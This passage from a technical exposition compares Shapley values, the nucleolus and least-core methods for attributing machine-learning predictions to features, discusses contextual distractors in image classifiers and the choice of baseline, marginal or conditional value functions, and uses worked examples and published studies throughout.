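But the Shapley value passes a different version of the test. In 1989, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell changed what A gets when it helps another player. A now gets its Shapley value in the smaller game it is helping with, instead of a fixed 17 points. In the game with only A and B, A gets 13, which leaves B with 7. In the game with only A and C, A gets 10, which leaves C with 0. B and C split the remaining 8 points equally, so B gets 11 and C gets 4. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that only the Shapley value satisfies both this kind of consistency and the same rule for two players.

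The Shapley value and the nucleolus are each the only rule that satisfies a particular set of axioms, so uniqueness can't settle the choice between them. We have to ask what we lose by giving up the axioms that each one violates.

### What the nucleolus gives up

The nucleolus satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition, so by the uniqueness proof it must violate additivity. We can see this by splitting the example into two games.

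| Game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10A + 4B + 6AB | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| 12ABC | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of the two nucleoli | 17 | 11 | 4 |
| Nucleolus of the whole game | 16 | 10 | 6 |

The sum is the Shapley value of the combined game. Compared with that sum, the nucleolus of the combined game gives A and B one point less each and C two points more, even though C has no part in the first game. So the nucleolus for a random forest need not be the average of the nucleoli of its trees.

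In *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (2021), Yan and Procaccia propose the core for explaining machine-learning models and argue that additivity is dispensable. Researchers who assign values to training data usually defend additivity on the grounds that the scores for individual test examples should add up to the score for the whole test set. Yan and Procaccia reply that we could define the game on the whole test set from the start. They prefer the egalitarian least core, which is the least-core allocation with the smallest sum of squared credits. Weida Li and colleagues prove in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) that this rule satisfies efficiency, equal treatment of interchangeable players and three other axioms on their list, and gives up only linearity.

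This defence works for additivity but doesn't address strong monotonicity. By Young's theorem, any efficient and symmetric rule other than the Shapley value violates strong monotonicity too, so the monotonicity axiom on Li and colleagues' list must be a weaker one.

Adding the term 6BC to the model produces the violation. The full output rises to 38, but the term doesn't involve A, so A's marginal contributions and its Shapley value of 17 stay the same. For the nucleolus, we solve 14 + 3t = 38, which gives t = 8 and credits of 18, 12 and 8. A's nucleolus credit has risen from 16 to 18 because of an interaction between two other features.

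It can also move in the wrong direction. Removing 6BC from this new model and increasing A's own effect from 10 to 11 makes A add one point more to every coalition, but lowers its credit from 18 to 17. The previous section gave this kind of behaviour as a reason to reject Saabas values.

In other cases, the nucleolus stays the same when it seems that it should change. Suppose that B and C together produced 10 points instead of 4, with the rest of the table unchanged. A would then add 22 points to them instead of 28, so its Shapley value would fall from 17 to 15. The nucleolus would still be (16, 10, 6), because the coalition of B and C would have an excess of −6, no larger than that of several other coalitions. The nucleolus depends on the coalitions with the largest excesses, and the values of the others can change within limits without affecting it.

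### Can a group of features object?

In economics, a positive excess gives the members of a coalition a reason to leave. Yan and Procaccia consider stability crucial for setting prices when companies sell training data, because a group of sellers can withdraw its data if it receives less than the data would earn separately. They also cite behavioural studies in which the core predicted better than the Shapley value how people divide payments in markets.

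Features can't withdraw from a coalition, and they receive no payment. We also can't infer much about how people read an explanation of a loan decision from how they bargain when they can walk away. Using the core for feature attribution therefore needs another justification.

Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, suggest an objection that doesn't require any feature to leave. If three features jointly account for most of a prediction but receive less credit than they could account for by themselves, a critic can challenge the explanation on its own terms. Such a shortfall, called a positive excess, is reasonable to check for, but it isn't always a fault in the explanation. In the OR example, it is unavoidable and shows only that the two values duplicate each other.

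They also use the bargaining set, which is less strict than the core. Feature i has an objection against feature j if some coalition that includes i but not j could divide its worth so that every member gets more than its current credit. The objection fails if some coalition that includes j but not i is worth enough to give any members shared with the first coalition at least what they would get there, and its other members at least their current credit. The bargaining set contains the allocations against which every objection fails. It includes the whole core and always contains the nucleolus, even if the core is empty.

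### When the two rules agree

In the pairwise part of the example, the nucleolus was the same as the Shapley value. Delbianco and Tohmé prove that the two are equal in every game where no dividend involves more than two features, even if some dividends are negative.

The Shapley value gives each feature its own dividend and half of the dividend of every pair it belongs to. A coalition S therefore gets everything it produces by itself, plus half of the dividends of the pairs that have one member inside S and one outside. If those dividends sum to c(S), the excess of S is −c(S)/2. The complement of S, meaning all the other features, is split from S by the same pairs, so its excess is also −c(S)/2.

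For any efficient allocation, these two excesses add up to v(S) + v(N∖S) − v(N) = −c(S), so lowering one raises the other. The Shapley value makes the two equal for every coalition, so any other efficient allocation increases at least one excess. Among the excesses that change, the largest is always higher under the new allocation, so the Shapley value is the nucleolus.

An interaction among three features breaks this balance. In the example, the Shapley value gives C 4 of the 12 points in the triple and gives A and B the other 8, so C has an excess of −4 and the coalition of A and B has an excess of −8. The nucleolus gives C two more points, which makes both excesses −6.

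#### Phone prices

Delbianco and Tohmé apply these ideas to a game for explaining how a model's predictions vary over a dataset, rather than why it made a single prediction. The worth of S is the variance of the predictions when only the features in S take their observed values and the others stay at a baseline. For a linear model with coefficients β, the dividend of feature i is βᵢ²Var(xᵢ), and the dividend of a pair is 2βᵢβⱼCov(xᵢ, xⱼ). Sets of three or more features have zero dividend, so the two rules agree for every linear model. Correlated features can interact in this game even if the model simply adds their effects.

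Their first application is a linear regression that predicts the logarithm of price for 807 mobile phones from seven characteristics. The Shapley value and the nucleolus both attribute 46.6% of the variance in the predictions to customer rating, 30.0% to storage and 16.3% to battery capacity.

They also report a stability band for each feature, the range of credit it can receive across the core, or across the least core if the core is empty. Ratings can get from 30.0% to 63.3%, but the main camera can get only 4.5% to 8.9%. In the three-feature example, A's band runs from 10 to 28. A band shows how much of a feature's score depends on how we split shared points, and we can report it alongside the Shapley value.

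Many people measure a feature's overall importance by averaging its absolute SHAP scores over a dataset. After rescaling, this gives the main camera 12.6%, which is above its band, while ratings, storage and battery capacity together get 5 percentage points less than they are worth. Delbianco and Tohmé find that ratings have an objection against the camera to which there is no counter-objection. This counts against using the averages as shares of variance, which they were never meant to be. The Shapley value of the variance game gives each feature a share at the centre of its band.

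Refitting the regression on 50 random resamples of the data gave a non-empty core in only 42% of them. The violations were tiny, with a median largest excess of 0.08% of the variance across all 50 resamples. Whether an allocation passes the strict test for being in the core can therefore depend on small chance differences in the data.

#### Retail orders

The second application uses a model of 300 decision trees to predict the size of retail orders from 15 features. Delbianco and Tohmé evaluated all 32,768 coalitions of features on 500 orders. This game has many interactions among three or more features, and its core is empty. Every allocation leaves some coalition short of its worth by at least 61% of the total variance.

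The two rules disagree here, most of all on profit margin, where the gap is 0.185 of the variance. Six of the 15 Shapley values are outside the least-core bands.

| Feature | Shapley value | Nucleolus | Least-core band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | 0.322 | 0.434 | 0.395 to 0.496 |
| Unit price | 0.093 | 0.169 | 0.135 to 0.183 |
| Margin | −0.011 | −0.197 | −0.296 to −0.104 |
| Product ID | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.075 to 0.079 |
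| Shipping lead time | 0.012 | −0.020 | −0.050 to 0.007 |
| Delivery lead time | 0.027 | −0.008 | −0.018 to 0.003 |

On new data, the forecaster did slightly worse than predicting the average every time, with an R² of −0.033 on later orders. Delbianco and Tohmé say that the scores describe the fitted model and do not explain why customers order more or less.

The largest excess under the Shapley value belongs to the coalition of store, product, discount, unit cost and sales channel, which gets about 0.57, or 0.79 less than its worth of about 1.36. These five features alone therefore produce 36% more variance than the full model. This may be partly because unit price, unit cost and margin are linearly dependent, so changing the cost while fixing the price and margin at their averages creates orders that could not exist. The nucleolus gives the largest excess the most influence, even when it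 comes from impossible inputs.

Some evidence favours the nucleolus. When Delbianco and Tohmé replaced features with their baseline values in order of importance, the predictions changed by an average of 0.412 with the nucleolus's ranking, 0.380 with the Shapley ranking and 0.325 with a random one. That advantage is small and comes from one model. The test also uses only the order of the features, while the nucleolus and the Shapley value differ mostly in the size of the scores.

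They also approximated the game from 2,000 coalitions using only single features and pairs. The approximation had an R² of about 0.90 on the remaining coalitions, but its nucleolus was still wrong by up to 0.18 for some features. Their theorem explains this error, because the nucleolus of a pairwise approximation always equals its Shapley value. Adding interactions among three features reduced the largest error to 0.018.

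### Contextual distractors

Image classifiers give a more concrete reason to consider the least core. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) define a contextual distractor as a region that lowers the score of the class we are explaining when we add it to the rest of the image. The same region may raise the score when little else is visible. An average over many partial images can then give the region positive credit, even though it lowers the score in the full image.

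*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026), a companion paper by the same three researchers, gives a small example with four useful features that add 6, 8, 12 and 14 points and two distractors that add 5 points each. A bonus of 60 points applies if all four useful features are present and both distractors are absent. The full input is worth 50 points, but the four useful features alone are worth 100.

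The Shapley value gives each distractor +3, its average contribution over all orders. In 29 out of 30 orders, a distractor adds 5 points. In the rest, it comes straight after the four useful features and lowers the total by 55, because it adds 5 but removes the bonus.

The nucleolus gives each distractor −10 points. If the two distractors get d points in total, the useful features get 50 − d, so the useful features' excess is 50 + d and the distractors' excess as a pair is 10 − d. The larger excess is smallest when the two are equal, at d = −20, and the distractors split this total equally.

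Removing features one at a time would not reveal the harm here. If we remove one distractor from the full input, the output falls by 5, because the other still blocks the bonus. So the nucleolus reveals harm that both the Shapley value and this simple check miss. But its score of −10 does not show that each distractor raises the output for 31 of the 32 coalitions it could join, so neither the nucleolus nor the Shapley value shows both the harm and the more common increases.

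Shapley values also depend on the choice of players. If we treat the two distractors as one player, its Shapley value is −2, but their separate values add up to +6. The pair adds 10 points to any group of zero to three useful features and removes 50 from the group of four, so the average over the five group sizes is (4 × 10 − 50)/5 = −2.

#### Why the least core gives distractors less

Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem generalises this example. Let D be the distractor, R the rest of the image and ε* the largest excess in the least core. Since the excess of R is at most ε*, R gets at least v(R) − ε*. That leaves at most v(N) − v(R) + ε* for D. Here v(N) − v(R) is the effect of adding D to R, which is negative for a distractor.

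A semivalue instead averages D's effect over smaller contexts as well. Nagarajan and colleagues assume that D's average effect never increases as more of the image becomes visible. Under this assumption, the semivalue exceeds the least-core credit by at least D's average effect minus its final effect minus ε*. In the six-player game, with the pair as one player, this lower bound is −2 − (−50) − 30 = 18. The actual gap is also 18, since the Shapley value gives the pair −2 and the least core gives it −20. If ε* is large, this bound may not guarantee a gap.

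#### The image experiments

To test this, they trained classifiers to recognise dogs, cats and birds after adding a red marker to every dog image and 30% of the cat images. The marker became a sign of a dog, but it could still raise the cat score when most of a cat image was hidden. They also looked for natural distractors in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one picture of a stove, the flames lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80 when most of the other evidence was visible. The Shapley value gave the flames 3.60, and the least core gave them 0.85.

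The table shows the average credit for two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The marker scores are averages per image patch, while the ImageNet scores are totals for a region.

| Region | Classifier | Shapley value | Least core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red marker | ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Red marker | ViT-B/16 | 0.419 | −0.221 |
| ImageNet distractor | ResNet-50 | 2.338 | 1.262 |
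| ImageNet distractor | ViT-B/16 | 2.177 | 1.645 |
| Random ImageNet region | ResNet-50 | 0.614 | 0.838 |
| Random ImageNet region | ViT-B/16 | 1.810 | 1.959 |

The random regions are a useful control because they show that the least core doesn't simply give less credit to every region. But Nagarajan and colleagues selected the distractors for having a positive effect in weak contexts and a negative one in strong contexts, and they caution that the results apply only to this group. In three of the four distractor rows, the least core also gives the distractor positive credit on average, so a reader of those scores would conclude that the region helps a little rather than does harm.

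The theorem also doesn't cover the approximation to the least core used in the experiments. Its proof relies on the excess of R, the complete image without the distractor. With 49 or 64 patches there are far too many coalitions to list, so the experiments used a random sample of coalitions, including each patch with probability 1/2, and added only the empty and full images. R had almost no chance of being in the sample.

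We could also keep averaging but give more weight to nearly complete images. Nagarajan and colleagues tried this with weighted versions of the Banzhaf value, treating the marker as one player. For ResNet-50, including each of the other patches with probability 0.2 gave the marker 0.457 more than the least core did. With probability 0.8, it gave the marker 0.145 less. Unlike the least core, these rules satisfy additivity and strong monotonicity, but they are not efficient. Nagarajan and colleagues also point out that they risk overlooking a feature that helps when less of the image is visible.

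If we already suspect a region, we can test it directly by running the model with and without it. The least core would be most useful for finding harmful groups that nobody has thought to test, but this requires a reliable way to compute it.

### Choosing an allocation and computing it

The least core of the six-player game contains many allocations. A standard linear programming solver returned one that gives +5 points to one of the two identical distractors and −25 to the other. The egalitarian least core gives each distractor −10, but it also gives each of the four useful features 17.5, even though their contributions differ. The nucleolus gives the useful features 13.5, 15.5, 19.5 and 21.5, which differ by the same amounts as their contributions of 6, 8, 12 and 14.

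Kera and colleagues compared these choices on 60 artificial games with 10 or 14 players. They measured how well each method ranked the distractors below all other players, where 1 is a perfect score. With every coalition, the Shapley value scored 0.794, the solver's arbitrary allocation 0.826, and the egalitarian least core 1. With a random 10% of the coalitions, the Shapley value fell to 0.546 and the egalitarian least core to 0.879. The least-core methods still identified the useful players almost perfectly, so sampling mainly made them worse at finding harmful ones.

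Suppose a sample of the six-player game omits only one of the 64 coalitions, the one made up of the four useful features. Every other coalition's value is the sum of its members' individual contributions, so the least core gives each player exactly its own contribution. This raises each distractor's attribution from −10 to +5, which is higher than its Shapley value.

This also limits what Yan and Procaccia's sampling results guarantee. They prove that solving the problem on a random sample of coalitions produces, with high probability, credits under which at most a small fraction δ of coalitions exceed the true least-core excess. For a fixed confidence level, the required sample size grows only in proportion to n/δ², where n is the number of players. In the six-player game, the credits that give each distractor +5 violate the requirement for just one of the 64 coalitions. They therefore satisfy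 the guarantee for any δ of at least 1/64, even though that coalition is the only one that reveals the harm.

Yan and Procaccia prove that sampling can't work well for the nucleolus in general. A deterministic algorithm needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as 2^(n/3) to get close to the correct excess for most coalitions in every game. They also point out that in some games, uniformly sampled coalitions are not enough to approximate the Shapley value. In feature attribution, though, we can choose which coalitions to run, and the error in the Shapley value from averaging over m random orders shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

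*Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024) avoids solving large linear programs by repeatedly adjusting the credits to reduce the excess of sampled coalitions. But its method requires all credits to be at least 0, so it can't identify a feature as harmful.

Kera and colleagues instead propose the entropic least core, which replaces the largest excess with a smooth approximation:

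η log Σ exp(e(S, x)/η), summed over all coalitions except the empty one and N

Coalitions with a larger excess dominate the sum, increasingly so as η shrinks. For any positive η there is exactly one best allocation, and it approaches the nucleolus as η approaches 0. Computing this allocation took about 5 seconds for a game with 16 features. Their exact nucleolus solver took about 36 minutes on average when it finished, and half of its runs reached the one-hour limit. Delbianco and Tohmé's solver needed about three seconds for the 15-feature retail game, so the time depends heavily on the solver and the game. These times exclude running the model on every coalition, which Delbianco and Tohmé consider feasible for up to roughly 20 features.

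The evidence that the least core is more useful in practice comes mostly from valuing training examples, not features. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, repeated Yan and Procaccia's experiments and found that the least core was better than the Shapley value at identifying the most valuable examples. In other respects it was similar or worse, and it took more computation. Kera and colleagues later got better results with the entropic least core. On artificial data, removing the examples it ranked highest reduced accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points more than removing those the Shapley value ranked highest. On photographs of dogs and fish, it reduced accuracy by less than 1 point more. They still consider it an open question which practical tasks would benefit from finding contextual distractors.

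## Is the attribution still unique once absence has to be defined?

The uniqueness theorem gives one set of scores for a given table of v. But a model and an input don't determine the table, because most entries depend on how we define the model's output when some features are absent. In the main example, absent features took their values from a single baseline. Much of the software instead averages the output over values from a dataset, and there are two main ways to do this.

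Write X for an input drawn at random from the data, and E for an average over such inputs. The three main games are:

- Baseline: v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere) − f(x′)
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x on S, X elsewhere)] − E[f(X)]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X equals x on S] − E[f(X)]

Suppose a model uses a loan applicant's age and income, and only the age, 22, is present. The baseline game fills in one fixed income. The marginal game averages the model's output over the incomes of everyone in the dataset, and the conditional game averages it over the incomes of 22-year-olds. Many papers call the marginal game interventional and the conditional game observational. These two games are the same if the features are independent, but can differ a great deal otherwise.

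### Credit for an unused feature

Take the model f = x₁, and suppose a second feature, x₂, always equals x₁. Both are 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so each averages 0. We want to explain the model's output when both are 1.

| Coalition | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are (1, 0) in the marginal game and (½, ½) in the conditional game. A baseline of 0 gives the same result as the marginal game here. In the conditional game, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so knowing x₂ alone raises the expected output to 1. The conditional game therefore has the same table as the OR example with a baseline of 0, and the axioms require an equal split.

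Every Shapley axiom therefore holds in both games, yet in the second, half the credit goes to a feature that the model never uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains this with a similar example. The null player condition is about the game v, but we usually care whether the model f uses the feature.

In the baseline and marginal games, an unused feature is always a null player, because replacing its value never changes the output. In the conditional game, fixing an unused feature can change which values of the other features we average over, so the feature may not be a null player. In the baseline game, even a feature the model relies on heavily is a null player, and gets 0, if its value equals its baseline value.

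*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) compares four games on two models that recommend whether a moving company should hire an applicant. The first model recommends every man, and the second recommends every man who is good at lifting. In the data, 90% of applicants are men and 50% are good lifters, all of whom are men. The table shows the exact Shapley values for a man who is a good lifter.

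| How absent features get their values | First model: male | First model: lifting | Second model: male | Second model: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal | 0.10 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All possible values equally likely | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The scores don't add up to the same total in every row. The first model outputs 1 for this man and 0.9 on average, which leaves 0.1 to divide. If we treat men and women as equally common, the average falls to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and the average, but it doesn't determine which average to use.

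The conditional scores for the first model would also mislead anyone checking it for discrimination, because sex and lifting ability get equal credit even though the model's hiring decisions depend only on sex.

### Axioms about the model

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness result is meaningless because there are so many versions of the Shapley value. The theorem still holds for each game, but it gives no reason to prefer one game to another.

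Much of their criticism targets the conditional version. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional version still gave credit to the other seven. It was also very sensitive to how they estimated the averages. Suppose we average only over training examples that match the input exactly, and each of the input's values occurs just once in the data. Any single feature then identifies the example and gets all the credit when it comes first, so all the features end up with equal scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data caused this. Counting nearby values as matches avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

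Sundararajan and Najmi also say that the conditional version violates additivity. In their example, one model outputs y² and another outputs x. At the input x = y = 5, a rare combination, the outputs are about 22.5 and 4 above average. They explain each model using only its own feature, so y gets about 22.5 from the first model and nothing from the second. Additivity would therefore give y about 22.5 for the sum of the models, but x and y get about 13.25 each.

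But this comparison changes which features count as players. If both features are players throughout, y gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25, as additivity requires. The example instead shows that adding an unused feature to the list of players can change the other features' scores.

This happens with real data too. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but when they added it to the conditional explanation, it received credit and the other features became relatively less important.

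#### Baseline Shapley

To get a uniqueness theorem that applies to models, Sundararajan and Najmi restate the axioms in terms of f, the input and the baseline. Efficiency and linearity are much the same as before. An unused feature must get 0. If the model treats two features identically, they must get equal scores whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. They then add two axioms:

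- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the scores.
- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls when a feature increases, increasing that feature must not lower its score.

Under some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all six axioms. The proof adapts a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a service among people who demand different amounts of it. The theorem as stated for models omits efficiency, but efficiency is needed because a method that gives every feature 0 satisfies the other five axioms.

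Demand monotonicity excludes Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is 0 for both, and x₂ = 2. Along the line, only the feature with the smaller value affects the output. Integrated Gradients therefore gives x₁ a score of 1 when x₁ = 1 but 0 when x₁ = 3, even though the output rises from 1 to 2. For the same change, the Baseline Shapley score of x₁ rises from ½ to 1.

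The theorem leaves the choice of baseline open. Sarpong and Commey use the model x₁x₂ with an input of (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature ½, but a baseline of (1, 0) gives all the credit to x₂. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful. To explain a loan refusal to an applicant, we could set the baseline age to the applicant's own age so that the explanation covers only things the applicant can change, but the same baseline would hide age discrimination from an auditor.

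If no single baseline stands out, we can average the Baseline Shapley scores over many baselines drawn from the data. This gives the Shapley values of the marginal game. Merrick and Taly therefore interpret these values as a comparison between the input and a chosen group of other inputs. For example, we could compare a refused loan applicant with all applicants or only with approved ones. The variation between individual comparisons also gives a confidence interval for each score.

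The averages still satisfy linearity and give 0 to unused features, but they can violate symmetry. Suppose a model adds two independent features, where x₁ is 2 with probability p and otherwise 1, and x₂ is 2 with probability q and otherwise 1. If both are 2, their scores are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ unless p = q. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues think the difference makes sense, because a value further from its average contributes more to the prediction's distance from the average.

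### The causal argument for the marginal game

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal ones by assuming the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal expectations are the right definition, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately were making it worse.

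They distinguish between a person's real characteristics and the numbers entered into the model. In the real world, exercise may affect blood pressure, or a third factor may affect both. Inside the computer, though, the inputs cause the output, and changing one input leaves the others as they were. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator describes this kind of intervention:

E[output | do(inputs in S = x)] = E[f(x on S, X elsewhere)]

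The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. The conditional expectation is what we would predict after observing the inputs in S, and those inputs also give us information about the others. In the duplicate-feature example, if we observe x₂ = 1, we know that x₁ = 1, but setting x₂ to 1 in the computer doesn't change the output.

This argument requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world, and the scores don't provide any. *Null importance* (2026) defines a separate notion for causes, under which a feature is causally null if setting it to different values would not change the distribution of the real outcome.

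Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor data. They defined each feature's correct score as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, and concluded that the marginal version was better. But for a linear model, this formula is exactly the marginal Shapley value. The experiments therefore measure how far the conditional scores are from the marginal ones, and can't show which version is better.

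### Inputs that cannot occur

The main objection to the marginal game is that it runs the model on combinations of features that never occur. Frye and colleagues called these impossible data points that lie off the data manifold, the region where real inputs are found. In the duplicate-feature example, the marginal game runs the model on an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

That caused no problem for the model f = x₁, but it does for f = 101x₁ − 100x₂. Because x₂ always equals x₁, the two models make the same prediction for every real input, and we could not tell them apart with any amount of data from the same source. Yet the marginal scores change to (101, −100), while the conditional scores stay at (½, ½).

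Which pair is more useful depends on the question. An engineer would want to know about the large coefficients, because an error of 0.01 in recording x₂ would change the output by 1. For someone who wants to know which features carry information about the prediction, 101 and −100 would be badly misleading.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming features are independent may give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They extend KernelSHAP to dependent features and find that their version gets closer to the true Shapley values. But they define the true values as the conditional ones, so they assume the answer in making the comparison, as Janzing and colleagues do.

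A linear example from Chen and colleagues shows how correlation affects the scores. The model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and all three equal 1 in the input. The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional scores are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. When ρ is 0.9, the conditional scores for x₂ and x₃ are 2.45 and 2.55, even though x₃'s coefficient is 50% larger.

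### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the two versions depends on the question. The marginal version is "true to the model" and suits questions about what a particular model does, while the conditional version is "true to the data" and suits questions about the relationships the model has learned from.

Their example for the marginal version uses loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was bound to happen because in a linear model for the log odds, a feature's marginal score is exactly how much the log odds change when we set it to its average. The test also changes each feature without adjusting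 the others, which a real applicant may not be able to do.

For the conditional version, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to use a few features from each correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because genes left out of the model could still get credit.

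Using a different model can bring the same benefit, and may be simpler than estimating conditional expectations if the aim is to learn about the data. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with an Elastic Net, a similar model that spreads its weights over correlated features, and the marginal scores then spread the credit too. With either approach, a high score doesn't establish that a gene affects the response, since a gene can get credit for being correlated with one that does.

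The two versions also suit different kinds of fairness checks. If a bank removes sex from its model, the marginal score for sex will be 0, which correctly shows that the model doesn't use it directly. The conditional score may still be non-zero, because other features can act as proxies for sex. Chen and colleagues suggest using the conditional score to detect bias through proxies, although they note that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can find proxies too. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that someone will see a non-zero score and wrongly conclude that the model uses the feature.

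### Estimating the conditional game

The marginal game is easy to estimate because we can fill in absent features by copying their values from random rows of the data. The conditional game is harder to estimate because it needs a different distribution for every coalition. In *RKHS-SHAP*, Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out that samples drawn for one input can't be reused for another, because the values we condition on have changed. They also cite evidence that earlier conditional estimators generate inputs outside the data distribution, the problem the conditional game was supposed to avoid. Their method estimates the conditional averages without first estimating the distributions, but works only for kernel methods, a family of models that includes support vector machines.

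Researchers are still working on the problem. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) fills in absent features from the training examples most similar to the input on the present features. This makes implausible combinations less likely, but the scores depend on the similarity measure and the number of neighbours. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) concerns importance over a whole dataset and notes that two software packages for the conditional version, shapr and xplainfi, provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees.

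### What people make of the different versions

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value in a study with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews, each time deciding whether a case involving credit, income, maternal health or card fraud was a risk. They saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values.

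The table gives odds ratios for five of the versions, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average rating.

| Version | Correct decision | Clear explanation | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Baseline of averages | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
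| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but with standard errors of up to 0.23, moderate effects in either direction are still possible. The conditional version raised confidence the most. Participants found the explanations clearest when each absent feature was drawn separately, even though this ignores all correlations and so makes unrealistic inputs a worse problem than in the marginal version. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that such explanations may be easier to understand. They recommend caution with the conditional version because it increased confidence without improving decisions.

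However, the participants saw approximate scores from a neural network trained to predict Shapley values. The network picked the same top feature as a more thorough calculation 80% of the time for the marginal version, but only 63% of the time for the conditional version. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the differences between versions to their definitions, not to approximation errors. The lower agreement for the conditional version makes that explanation harder to accept there.

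### Reporting the choice

The term "SHAP values" doesn't specify which game produced them. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the marginal version as the most common. TreeSHAP, a fast method for decision trees, offers the marginal version and one that estimates the effect of absent features from how the training examples divide at each split. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, recent releases use the marginal version by default. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked Lundberg what an earlier version assumed about the data, he replied that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

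Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions and argue that researchers should report their assumptions along with the scores. For Shapley values, this means reporting at least the value function and the baseline or reference data. In the duplicate-feature example, scores of (½, ½) could be conditional scores for a model that uses only x₁, or marginal scores for a model that averages x₁ and x₂. If the law prohibited lenders from using x₂, only the first model would comply.

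## Do the axioms make an attribution useful?

For a given table of v, only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms. But people usually want an explanation to answer some other question, such as whether a higher income would get this applicant the loan, which features they can ignore, or which features to keep when they retrain the model. The axioms don't refer to any of these questions, so we need a separate argument that the scores can be used to answer them.

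Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, say the case for Shapley explanations rests on their mathematical properties and their suitability for the purposes people have in mind, and they dispute both. Afchar, Guigue and Hennequin (2021) point out in *Towards Rigorous Interpretations* that there is usually no ground-truth attribution and that definitions of "relevance" are not always consistent, so we can't settle the matter by comparing the scores with correct ones. We can, however, pick one precise question and check whether we can answer it from the scores.

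### What happens if a feature changes slightly?

Someone refused a loan may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise their score. Here are two models, each with a single feature that takes the values 1 to 5 equally often in the data.

| Value of the feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model P | 0 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Output of model Q | 0 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

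Models P and Q both output 10 when the feature is 3, and both average 6. Because there is only one feature, efficiency fixes its score at 10 − 6 = 4 in both models. But raising the feature from 3 to 4 raises P's output by 2 and lowers Q's by 2, so a reader can't tell from the score which way the output will move.

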